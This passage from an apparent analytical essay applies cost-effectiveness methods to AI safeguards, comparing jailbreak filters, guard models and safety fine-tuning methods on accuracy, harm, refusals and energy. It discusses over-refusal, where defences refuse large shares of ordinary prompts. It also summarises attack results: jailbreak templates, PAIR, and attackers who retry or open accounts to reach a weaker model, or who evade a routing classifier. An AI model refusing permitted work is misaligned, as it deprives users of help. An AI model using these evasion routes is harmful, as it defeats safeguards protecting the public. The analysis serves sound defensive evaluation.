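Nine human experts estimated the values in one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and language models playing the part of experts estimated the values in all nine. For the ransomware model, the language models' probabilities were within 15% of the human experts', but their figures for quantities such as attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. When these values were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the added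 risk could be more than ten times as large as the language models'. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from factors other than the chance of success, which is the only factor that a jailbreak test addresses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their models leave out any improvement in defences.

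*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates deaths from biological attacks using a chain of six numbers, from how many people have relevant training to how many would die in an epidemic. Without AI assistance, the central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the estimate would rise to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Any cost per death avoided calculated from this chain would be almost as uncertain. The 14,000 is also a median, while a cost-effectiveness analysis needs the mean, which could be several times higher because an enormous epidemic is possible.

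Besides using these chains to estimate the danger, an analyst needs to know how much of it a safeguard removes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of leading models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

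If we take these medians at face value, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. But this is the combined effect of all the safeguards. An AI company that credited all of it to its jailbreak filter would be ignoring the DNA screening, which might have prevented many of the same attacks without any filter.

Forecasters also expect harm to rise more slowly than the surrogate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double, rather than rise fivefold as it would if harm were proportional to the surrogate.

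### Layered safeguards

It is tempting to calculate the effect of several safeguards from separate tests of each. If two filters each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 4%. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each filter alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through 12%, three times as much as the independent calculation predicts.

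Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well such predictions work. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests in three runs. Five of the safeguards were a guard model (a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters), two filters on the wording of the prompt, and two probes that read the model's internal state. The other two were an instruction encouraging refusal and a method that alters the prompt several times and takes a vote on the answers. The attacking program searched for prompts that would get past each safeguard, and then for prompts that would get past all seven together.

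| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8 of 100 |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26 of 100 |
| The other six together | 57% | 82 of 100 |
| All seven | 2% | 83 of 100 |

The guard model prevents 71 successful attacks per hundred and causes 18 extra refusals. Adding the other six causes 57 more refusals and reduces successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guard model alone dominates the other six without it.

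Based on separate tests, the six safeguards should have let through 47% of attacks, but they let through 57%. Safeguards fail together partly because some harmful requests easily get past any of them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation between the six fell by 71%. Against this attacker, four of the seven safeguards also returned the model's own answer to nearly every attack prompt, so adding one of them to another could not help.

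The prediction for refusals was worse. When tested separately, the seven safeguards caused the model to refuse 60 harmless prompts between them, but the full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. The instruction and the voting method change what the model writes, so combining them produced refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. The developer therefore has to test the assembled system on harmless requests as well as attacks.

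These results depend on the attacker and the model. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, the guard model let through 19% of attacks rather than 3%, although this attacker tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. The other safeguards might help more against this attacker. On Llama 2, a more cautious model of the same period, the full stack let through none of 300 attacks but refused every harmless prompt. Even without safeguards, Llama 2 refused half of the first set. Neither model is close to current commercial systems, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to them.

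How the layers are arranged also matters. In this stack, any safeguard could block a request alone. In OpenAI's monitoring, early layers pass suspicious cases to later ones, which can clear them. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of harmless requests. If either can block a request, the pair catches 99% of attacks and blocks 19% of harmless requests. If both must agree, the pair catches 81% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests.

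## Calculating the ratios and finding the efficient options

Once an analyst has a cost and an effect for every option, finding the efficient ones takes five steps.

1. Sort the options from least to most effective.
2. Drop every dominated option.
3. Calculate each remaining option's ICER against the option just before it in the list.
4. If an option's ICER is higher than that of the next, more effective option, drop it.
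5. Recalculate the ICERs, and repeat step 4 until they rise all the way down the list.

Step 4 removes extendedly dominated options. Suppose a middle option costs £10 per extra unit of effect, and moving from it to the most effective option costs only £2 per extra unit. Anyone willing to pay £10 per unit would also pay £2, so nobody would stop at the middle option. The options that remain after this step form the efficiency frontier.

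### A worked example with a reasoning model

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. Its main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Huang and colleagues gave it one of two kinds of safety training, each with 1,000 examples of harmful requests. In the SafeChain examples, the model reasons at length about the request before it answers safely. In the DirectRefusal examples, its reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

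Training took 0.17 hours for DirectRefusal and 0.25 hours for SafeChain on eight H200 chips, or 1.3 and 2.0 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, neither would cost more than $4, so the loss that matters is in accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as the average score on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

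To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection, and a moderation model judged the answers. Their "harmful score" is the percentage it judged harmful. Some of this harm is slight. In one of the paper's examples, the question asked for a Spanish swear word. The untreated model found one, the SafeChain version wrongly concluded that there was no such word, and both answers counted as harmful.

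Huang and colleagues did not calculate ICERs, but an analyst can do so from their results. The cost is accuracy points lost, and the effect is harm points avoided.

| Option | Accuracy | Harmful score | ICER, first pass | ICER, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, untreated | 63.40 | 60.40 | – | – |
| Reasoning model with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Base model, without reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 | 1.10 | Extendedly dominated |
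| Reasoning model with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

SafeChain loses 7.09 accuracy points and avoids 29.6 harm points, for an ICER of 0.24 accuracy points per harm point avoided. (The paper's text gives the harm reduction as 29.1, but its table gives 29.6.) Moving from SafeChain to the base model loses another 15.55 accuracy points and avoids another 14.1 harm points, for an ICER of 1.10. Moving from the base model to DirectRefusal has a lower ICER, 0.52, so the analyst excludes the base model and compares DirectRefusal with SafeChain. DirectRefusal loses 23.82 more accuracy points than SafeChain and avoids 30.0 more harm points, for an ICER of 0.79.

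These ratios depend on how the researchers combined the three tests. Because each test has equal weight, one AIME24 problem affects the average about 17 times as much as one MATH500 problem. SafeChain reduced the number of AIME24 problems solved from 12 to 9, and those three problems account for nearly half of its measured loss. If all 728 questions count equally, SafeChain's ICER falls to 0.18 and DirectRefusal's rises to 1.05, but the base model is still extendedly dominated.

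The options Huang and colleagues tested do not include skipping the reasoning training and teaching the base model to refuse. That might be better for a developer that wanted a very low harmful score, because DirectRefusal left the reasoning model less accurate than the base model it came from. The researchers also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which later work found to be common after DirectRefusal training.

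### Average and incremental ratios

Compared directly with the untreated model, DirectRefusal loses 30.91 points of accuracy and avoids 59.6 points of harm, an average ratio of 0.52. Moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal has a higher incremental ratio of 0.79. The average is lower because it includes the half of DirectRefusal's safety gain that SafeChain achieves at a ratio of 0.24. A developer willing to give up 0.6 accuracy points per harm point would choose DirectRefusal based on the average ratio, but should choose SafeChain because the incremental ratio exceeds that limit.

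Health economists warn against the same mistake. *Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China*, which compares several vaccination strategies, calls it inappropriate to calculate every ICER against a common reference when a buyer can choose only one strategy. The best-known illustration is a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on the stool guaiac test, which detects hidden blood that may come from bowel cancer. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended taking the test six times. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, gives the article's figures for 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer.

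| Tests per person | Cancers found | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per extra cancer found by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.96 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 6 | 72.00 | $2,441 | $47.1 million |

Six tests cost an average of only $2,441 per cancer found, but the sixth test cost about 19,000 times that much for each additional cancer it found, because the first five had already found almost all of them. According to Baker, the society reduced its recommended number of tests after the article appeared.

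Brown and Burrows (1990), in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, disputed the figure under the subtitle "$47 Million that never was". One reason to doubt it is that Neuhauser and Lewicki assumed every test has the same 11-in-12 chance of detecting a cancer, whatever the earlier results. Suppose instead that the test always detects 60 of the 72 cancers and detects each of the other 12 half the time. The first test still finds 66 cancers, but the sixth finds 0.19 instead of 0.0003, and the cost per extra cancer falls to about $67,000. If the test can never detect the cancers it missed at first, the sixth finds none. The incremental ratio is still the right one to use, but its value can depend almost entirely on an assumption when the last step adds very little effect.

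Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) include a similar last step in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that safety training damages reasoning because the examples are written by people or other models, in a style unlike the model's own, so they had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. They compared the original and reworded versions of the DirectRefusal data on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model.

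| Option | Accuracy | Harmful score | Average ratio | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.8 | 55.1 | – | – |
| Reworded DirectRefusal | 48.7 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Original DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 43 |

Compared with the reworded data, the original data avoids only 0.7 more harm points, or seven answers in a thousand, and loses 30.2 more accuracy points. Its ICER is 43 accuracy points per harm point, nearly 60 times its average ratio, so few developers would choose it.

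Xie and colleagues also tested original and reworded versions of two other datasets, and a base model without reasoning training. On BeaverTails, reworded DirectRefusal dominates all five of these options. Across their three other safety tests, however, it gave safe answers 96.3% of the time on average, compared with 98.1% for reworded STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples selected for quality. On that average, reworded STAR-1 joins the frontier, at about 2.6 points of accuracy lost per point of safety gained.

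### The same training on other models

Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on two more reasoning models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, which started from the same base model but had different reasoning training. They reported accuracy for these models only on GPQA. The table gives the ICERs on that test and includes s1.1-32B for comparison.

| Reasoning model | SafeChain | Base model | DirectRefusal |
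|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.24 | Extendedly dominated | 0.54, against SafeChain |
| DeepSeek32B | 0.12 | Dominated by DirectRefusal | 0.40, against SafeChain |
| LIMO32B | Dominated by doing nothing | Extendedly dominated | 0.52, against doing nothing |

SafeChain is efficient for two of the models, but on LIMO32B accuracy fell by 8.08 points and the harmful score rose by 1.0, so a developer would do better to leave that model alone. A rise of ten harmful answers in a thousand could be chance, but even if SafeChain had no effect on harm, the loss of accuracy would still make it a bad choice. An analyst who applied the ICER of 0.24 from s1.1-32B to LIMO32B would recommend training that makes the model worse at science and no safer.

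Training DeepSeek32B on SafeChain loses little accuracy per point of reduction in the harmful score, but the total reduction is small. The model answered two fewer GPQA questions correctly, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy loss was small because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. Xie and colleagues' rewording and several later methods build on this idea.

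### When mixing two options fails

Health economists often justify extended dominance by pointing out that a health system can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. For s1.1-32B, a company could similarly send 47% of its traffic to the DirectRefusal version and 53% to the SafeChain version. The harmful score would be 16.7, the same as the base model's, and the accuracy loss would be 18.3 points instead of 22.6.

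In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Extended Dominance, and Ethics*, Cantor (1994) objected that mixing treatments gives patients unequal care, and proposed a "coefficient of inequity", the smallest share of people who would get an inferior treatment if a mixture replaced the dominated option. Here, the company can send at most 65% of its traffic to DirectRefusal before it loses more accuracy than it would with the base model. At least 35% of requests would therefore go to the SafeChain version, which is less safe than the base model, and the rest would go to DirectRefusal, which is safer but much worse at mathematics.

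Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike most patients, they can often choose which half of a mixture they get. If the company assigns each request at random, someone who sends the same request three times has a 90% chance of reaching the SafeChain version at least once, and someone who sends it five times has a 98% chance. If the company assigns each account to one version, an attacker can open several accounts. Against such people the mixture is about as weak as SafeChain alone, with a harmful score of at least 30.8, even though the company has given up 11 more points of accuracy than it would have with SafeChain. Attackers can also retry against the base model, but retrying won't get them a weaker model.

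The company can still rule out the base model without mixing if it values every harm point equally, because the base model is not the best single choice at any value. The untreated model is best if a harm point is worth less than 0.24 accuracy points, SafeChain is best between 0.24 and 0.79, and DirectRefusal is best above 0.79.

Fixed limits change this. Suppose the company can't release a model with a harmful score above 20 or accept an accuracy loss of more than 25 points. Of the four options, only the base model meets both limits, and step 4 would have removed it. An analyst who knows of such limits should apply them before looking for extended dominance, unless mixing is possible.

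Routing requests to different models by content can work much better than a random mixture. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The company sends flagged requests to the DirectRefusal version and the rest to the untreated reasoning model. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the harmful score is 6.8 and the accuracy loss is 1.5 points, which dominates both SafeChain and the base model. Anthropic used a similar design when it passed flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model. But an attacker who learned to evade the classifier would face an untreated model, so the analyst should test this design as a separate option, with attacks aimed at the classifier.

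### Newer training methods

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, went further than rewording other models' examples and had the model write its own. They told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, and it then wrote its reasoning and refusal. After a guard model removed unsafe answers, they trained the original model on the rest, leaving out the instruction to refuse, and on its own answers to harmless requests. The method assumes that the model can already identify harmful requests but tends to comply with them anyway.

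On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe cut the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 38.21% to 9.63%. The average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. Both results were better than those of the untreated model and the five other methods compared, so ThinkSafe dominates them by these two measures. SafeChain raised the average rate of harmful answers on three tests from 29.8% to 41.5% and slightly lowered the reasoning score, so doing nothing would have been better, as on LIMO32B.

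ThinkSafe had a small cost: refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Lee and colleagues include these refusals in their "safety average", along with three rates of harmful answers, which puts a cost on the same side of the ratio as the effect. An analyst should remove the refusals from the average and report them separately.

The choice was less clear on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. ThinkSafe reduced its average rate of harmful answers on the three tests from 52.0% to 24.9% and lowered its reasoning score by only 0.11 points. Training on STAR-1 instead reduced harmful answers to 14.1% but lowered the reasoning score by another 3.06 points. STAR-1's ICER relative to ThinkSafe was therefore 0.28 points of reasoning lost for each percentage point reduction in harmful answers. Compared with the untreated model, the loss would seem to be only 0.08 points. The model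 trained on STAR-1 also refused 12.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the one trained with ThinkSafe.

When a method improves both safety and reasoning, its cost in accuracy is negative, and so is its ICER. ThinkSafe's ICER on Qwen3-4B is −0.09, since accuracy rose by 2.71 points and harm on HarmBench fell by 28.58. If harm had fallen by only 2.71 points, the ICER would have been −1, so treating a more negative ICER as better would favor the less safe version. Lee and colleagues instead report the gain in reasoning per unit of safety gained. In their main results for a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, this ratio is −0.05 because the model lost reasoning, but it would also be negative if the model had lost safety instead. Reporting the two changes themselves is clearer. *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit* (Paulden, 2020) argues that analysts don't need ICERs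 at all, because net benefit can serve the same purposes.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that ThinkSafe still wastes some of the training. ThinkSafe makes the model imitate whole answers that it wrote in advance, although the first few tokens mostly determine whether it complies or refuses. In their method, OPSA, the model writes a new answer during training. A frozen copy of the model, instructed how to treat the request, supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so they change most where the two differ most. The table shows their results on Qwen3-8B.

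| Option | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 27.33% | 0.80% | 84.04% |
| OPSA | 1.92% | 6.17% | 86.58% |
| ThinkSafe | 1.12% | 8.13% | 83.31% |

Leaving refusals aside, OPSA dominates the untreated model. ThinkSafe is slightly safer than OPSA, but it loses 3.27 more points of ability to avoid 0.80 more points of harm, an ICER of 4.1. Before OPSA existed, a developer would have compared ThinkSafe with the untreated model and found that it loses only 0.03 points of ability per point of harm avoided. ThinkSafe has not changed, but its ICER is now more than a hundred times higher because it is compared with OPSA. Published ICERs go out of date in this way whenever someone invents a better method.

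The comparison also depends on the attacker. Fu, Yu and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on 159 kinds of harmful request. Human-written templates succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B and 0.7% against OPSA. But at least one template worked for 90.6% of the requests with ThinkSafe and 61.6% with OPSA, so against an attacker who tries them all, OPSA is 29 percentage points safer as well as more capable. ThinkSafe was safer against PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. PAIR's success rates were 8.6% against ThinkSafe and 12.8% against OPSA, which gives ThinkSafe an ICER of 0.78 instead of 4.1.

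Compute costs can also matter when choosing among these methods. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B with an earlier form of on-policy self-distillation. ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, including the time to generate its data, while the earlier method took 37.2 hours. The slower method scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning and had a slightly better safety average. A variant of ThinkSafe that also penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless requests took 3.45 hours, came within 0.2 points of the slower method on reasoning and was safer. At this model size, the extra training time would cost well under $200, so a company might not care, but the difference could decide the choice for a model a thousand times larger.

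*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, with another language model grading the safety of both the reasoning and the answer. Whenever a safety update would reduce reasoning ability, the method removes the conflicting part of the update, much as the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek model, measuring safety and general ability on scales where higher is better.

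| Model size | Safety score | General ability | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.98 → 82.66 | 45.94 → 47.39 | +1.45 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.50 → 64.82 | −0.68 |
| 14 billion | 60.80 → 94.28 | 73.35 → 73.84 | +0.49 |

For the untreated 14-billion-parameter model, the paper gives a safety score of 65.80, but the individual results average 60.80. SAVeR² dominates the untreated model at two sizes, and at the third it loses 0.014 points of ability for each safety point gained. It also dominates every other method in the main comparison at all three sizes. Sun, Liu and colleagues count only losses as a tax and treat gains in ability as zero, whereas an incremental analysis should count both. Their rule gives an average tax of 0.23 points over the three sizes, although ability rose by an average of 0.42 points.

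The abstract's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax applies only to reasoning. In a separate test, false refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.67% for the untreated model to 22.33% for the treated one, even though the researchers had trained it on harmless requests to prevent this. Without that part of the training, the rate was 47.67% and the model was 2.9 points safer, so leaving it out adds 8.6 refusals per hundred harmless requests for each extra safety point. Doing nothing had dominated SafeChain on LIMO32B and Qwen3-4B, but on this test SafeChain was 7.6 points safer than the untreated model and refused only 2.00% of harmless requests. It is therefore the right comparator for SAVeR² when the tax is measured in false refusals.

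### Why results from different papers don't fit on one frontier

A single frontier for all these methods would be useful, but their scores come from different tests, models and training settings. Even results for the same model on the same test can disagree. For example, Lee and colleagues and Fu, Yu and colleagues got different results when they measured harmful answers from Qwen3-0.6B on HarmBench.

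| Option | Lee and colleagues | Fu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.44% | 83.20% |
| SafeChain | 58.64% | 56.58% |
| ThinkSafe | 40.37% | 7.58% |
| OPSA | Not tested | 4.42% |

An analyst who took ThinkSafe's result from its own paper and OPSA's from the later one would find OPSA 36 points safer. When the same researchers tested both, the difference was 3.2 points.

Medicine has a standard way to compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, the analyst subtracts one effect from the other:

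effect of A against B = effect of A against placebo − effect of B against placebo.

This is an adjusted indirect comparison. It preserves the comparison within each trial, so it can correct for one trial having sicker patients than the other if the drugs' effects don't depend on how sick the patients are.

Here the correction makes the error larger. OPSA reduced harmful answers by 78.8 points relative to its untreated model, and ThinkSafe by 28.1 points relative to its own, so the indirect estimate is that OPSA is 50.7 points safer. The main problem is probably that the two papers used different versions of ThinkSafe, much like two trials of a drug at different doses. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), while Fu, Yu and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights, which they note makes ThinkSafe stronger.

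DirectRefusal varies even more. It lowered accuracy by 30.9 points in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, by 39.3 in Xie and colleagues' and by 0.2 when Lee and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B, where it also reduced harm much less. An indirect comparison needs a shared option that the researchers trained in the same way and tested on the same model with the same prompts, judge and token limit. If the papers don't provide one, the analyst can train and test the leading methods side by side, which takes little compute for models of this size. Otherwise, it is safer to draw a separate frontier for each paper and check whether the same method does well on several of them.

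## Weighing several costs together and setting a threshold

Each ratio so far has divided one kind of cost by the safety gain, with any other costs listed separately. That works if the same option does best on every cost. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which cost the analyst chose, and someone has to decide how much a refusal matters compared with a wrong answer. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data for this problem. It covers eleven jailbreak defences on six open models, with measurements of unsafe answers, refusals, accuracy, tokens and energy.

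### How the ranking changes with the cost

Four of the defences show the range of results. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable each prompt is and blocks the most improbable ones. Self-Exam has the model check its own answer before releasing it. PriorityGoal adds a long instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and Self-Defend has the model check each request for harm before answering. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, one of the six models. The accuracy figures come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the undefended model solves 55% of them. The ordinary prompts are real users' questions from the Open Assistant collection.

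| Defence | Unsafe prompts answered | Accuracy points lost | Ordinary prompts refused | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | – | 2.0% | 2,580 joules |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 0 | 43.3% | 2,813 joules |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 0 | 3.5% | 2,856 joules |
| PriorityGoal | 10.55% | 7.2 | 0.0% | 2,122 joules |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 53.8 | 67.7% | 2,714 joules |

Compared with no defence, the filter appears to have no cost if only accuracy is counted, while PriorityGoal loses 0.41 accuracy points for each one-point reduction in unsafe answers. If only refusals are counted, the filter adds 83 points of refusals for each one-point reduction in unsafe answers, while PriorityGoal refuses fewer ordinary prompts than the undefended model. The next table applies the previous section's steps to all five options, once for each cost. The ratios are the extra cost per one-point reduction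 in unsafe answers.

| Option | ICER in accuracy | ICER in refusals | ICER in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |
| Perplexity filter | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |
| Self-Exam | Starting point | Dominated | Dominated |
| PriorityGoal | 0.48 points | Starting point | Starting point |
| Self-Defend | 4.9 points | 7.1 points | 62 joules |

The filter is inefficient on every cost. Self-Exam is slightly safer than the filter at the same accuracy, and PriorityGoal has lower refusal and energy costs than the filter and prevents far more unsafe answers.

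The refusal ratios also understate how many people a defence inconveniences, because ordinary prompts far outnumber unsafe ones. In a million prompts, if one in a thousand is unsafe, the filter prevents 5 unsafe answers and refuses about 413,000 additional harmless requests, which is over 80,000 refusals per unsafe answer prevented.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call simple filters of this kind "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and cost little to run, but elsewhere identify them as the defences most prone to over-refusal. The filter refused 42.9% to 44.9% of ordinary prompts on all six models and never reduced unsafe answers by more than 3.5 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, it reduced them by half a point, or one answer in 200. (Zhang and colleagues report 250 unsafe prompts, but their percentages fit 200.) A company that followed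 the advice would annoy a large share of its users for almost no measured gain in safety.

The test was not entirely fair to the filter, though. Perplexity filters are good at catching attacks that add a string of nonsense characters to a request, but the unsafe prompts in this experiment were plain questions. A less strict cut-off would also refuse fewer prompts. The filter might be worth having against the attacks it was designed for, but someone would have to measure that.

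PriorityGoal would be a risky default too. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of unsafe prompts answered from 7.5% to 25.6% and cut mathematics accuracy from 81% to 8%. Self-Defend refused two-thirds of ordinary prompts on Mistral-7B but only 4.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, where it also reduced unsafe answers to 1.5% with no loss on GSM8K, although accuracy on health questions fell by 40 points. All six models are small and date from 2024, so a company should use the same method to test its own model.

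Even on a single model, the ranking depends on the accuracy test. On law questions, Self-Defend lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy by only 0.5 points and PriorityGoal lowers it by 9.9, so Self-Defend dominates for a legal assistant judged on accuracy alone. Two columns of the first table may also count the same failure, since Mistral-7B's GSM8K score falls to 1% with Self-Defend, perhaps because the model refuses the problems. The ratios above use only full refusals because the paper seems to count partial ones inconsistently. For one defence on Phi-3.5-mini, the full and partial rates are 40.2% and 70.9%, which can't be separate groups because they add up to more than 100%.

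Energy use followed the tokens the model wrote much more closely than those it read, so the total number of tokens, a common measure of computing, can be misleading. PriorityGoal's long instruction multiplied total tokens by 2.5, but the answers were 22% shorter and energy use fell by 18%. SmoothLLM, a defence that sends the model several altered copies of each prompt, used six times as much energy as no defence and prevented only one more unsafe answer in 200. PriorityGoal's lower energy use saves money for the company that pays for electricity, but a customer who pays by the token would pay 15% more if written tokens cost five times as much as read ones. The shorter answers may also be less useful, and neither energy use nor the customer's bill measures that.

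### Putting a price on each cost

To combine the costs, the analyst multiplies each by a price and subtracts the total from the value of the safety gain:

net benefit = λΔE − (p₁Δq₁ + p₂Δq₂ + …).

Here ΔE is the extra effect, λ is the threshold (the most the decision-maker will give up for one more unit of effect), each Δq is the extra quantity of one cost, and each p is its price. Health economists usually need only one cost term. For example, *Cost-effectiveness of out-of-hospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure* multiplies QALYs by £20,000 and subtracts the cost of treatment. The option with the highest net benefit is best. With two options, the more effective one has the higher net benefit exactly when its ICER is below λ, so the two methods agree. Net benefit also avoids the ambiguity of negative ratios, since higher is always better.

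Suppose a company using Mistral-7B receives 900,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 unsafe requests. It values each refusal at 2p, each lost mathematics answer at 10p and each kilowatt-hour at 25p. These prices are invented, but the quantities follow from the measured rates.

| Defence | Unsafe answers prevented | Extra cost | Net benefit, λ = £50 | Net benefit, λ = £500 |
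|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 5 | £7,450 | −£7,200 | −£4,950 |
| Self-Exam | 24 | £290 | £900 | £11,600 |
| PriorityGoal | 175 | £330 | £8,400 | £86,900 |
| Self-Defend | 270 | £17,220 | −£3,700 | £117,800 |

PriorityGoal is the best choice if preventing an unsafe answer is worth £50, and Self-Defend is best if it is worth £500. The best choice changes at about £177, or at about £1,325 if each refusal costs 20p instead of 2p. Electricity never changes a total by more than £32, so the company should focus on finding out what a refusal costs and can use a rough figure for energy.

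Some of these prices, such as those of electricity and rented chips, are easy to find on the market, although a company with no spare chips should instead use the value of the work it gives up. Market prices can also help put a value on accuracy. If customers pay £5 more per thousand answers for a model that gets 50 more of them right, each extra correct answer is worth at least 10p to them.

Refusals have no market price, but a company could survey its users, asking them to choose between subscriptions that differ in price and in how often the model refuses. If a user is indifferent between a £20 monthly subscription with 10 refusals and a £19 one with 60, avoiding a refusal is worth 2p to that user. People don't always do what they say in surveys, so the company could also give a random half of its accounts a stricter filter and compare cancellations. This comparison would miss users who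 dislike the filter but stay because moving their work elsewhere is too much trouble. Neither method measures losses to people who don't use the service, such as a patient whose doctor couldn't get an answer.

Multiplying a fixed price by a quantity also assumes that every refusal costs the same. One refusal a month may hardly matter to a user, while ten in a day may make the service useless. The same number of refusals can therefore cost much more if they are concentrated among a few people, such as security researchers, so the company should price that group's refusals separately.

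If nobody can agree on the prices, the analyst can leave the weighing to the decision-maker. For example, the *General Methods* (2025) of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) lets the decision-maker weight the separate results when a treatment has several kinds of benefit. It mentions surveys of patients' preferences as another option. At an AI company, the analyst would similarly provide a table of costs with the prices at which the best option changes.

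### A single score is not a substitute for prices

The index in *EcoAlign*, safety × usefulness ÷ cost, also combines several measures, but it doesn't put prices on them. As a model works on an answer, the method explores several lines of reasoning and discards any with a step it classifies as unsafe. It scores the safety of each remaining line by its least safe step, so harmless advice at the end can't make up for harmful instructions at the beginning. It then chooses the line with the highest index among those that fit within a computing budget.

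The method worked well on GPT-4o but at a substantial cost. The table averages the paper's three safety tests and three usefulness tests. VLM-Guard is a simpler defence that filters or rewrites requests and answers.

| Option | Safety | Usefulness | Computing cost | Safety × usefulness ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 55.3 | 70.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| VLM-Guard | 79.4 | 67.2 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
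| EcoAlign | 91.8 | 85.9 | 21.2 | 0.04 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to whole methods, with the scores as fractions. The formula ranks the undefended model first and EcoAlign last, even though EcoAlign is much safer and more useful. The paper uses the formula only to choose between lines of reasoning within one search, where costs differ less. If a company used the formula to choose a defence, the cheapest option would nearly always win, because doubling the cost halves the score even when the cost is a fraction of a penny. Net benefit doesn't have this problem. A company that pays 0.1p for an undefended answer would pay about 2.1p with EcoAlign, and it can decide whether the improvement is worth the extra 2p.

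### Where a threshold comes from

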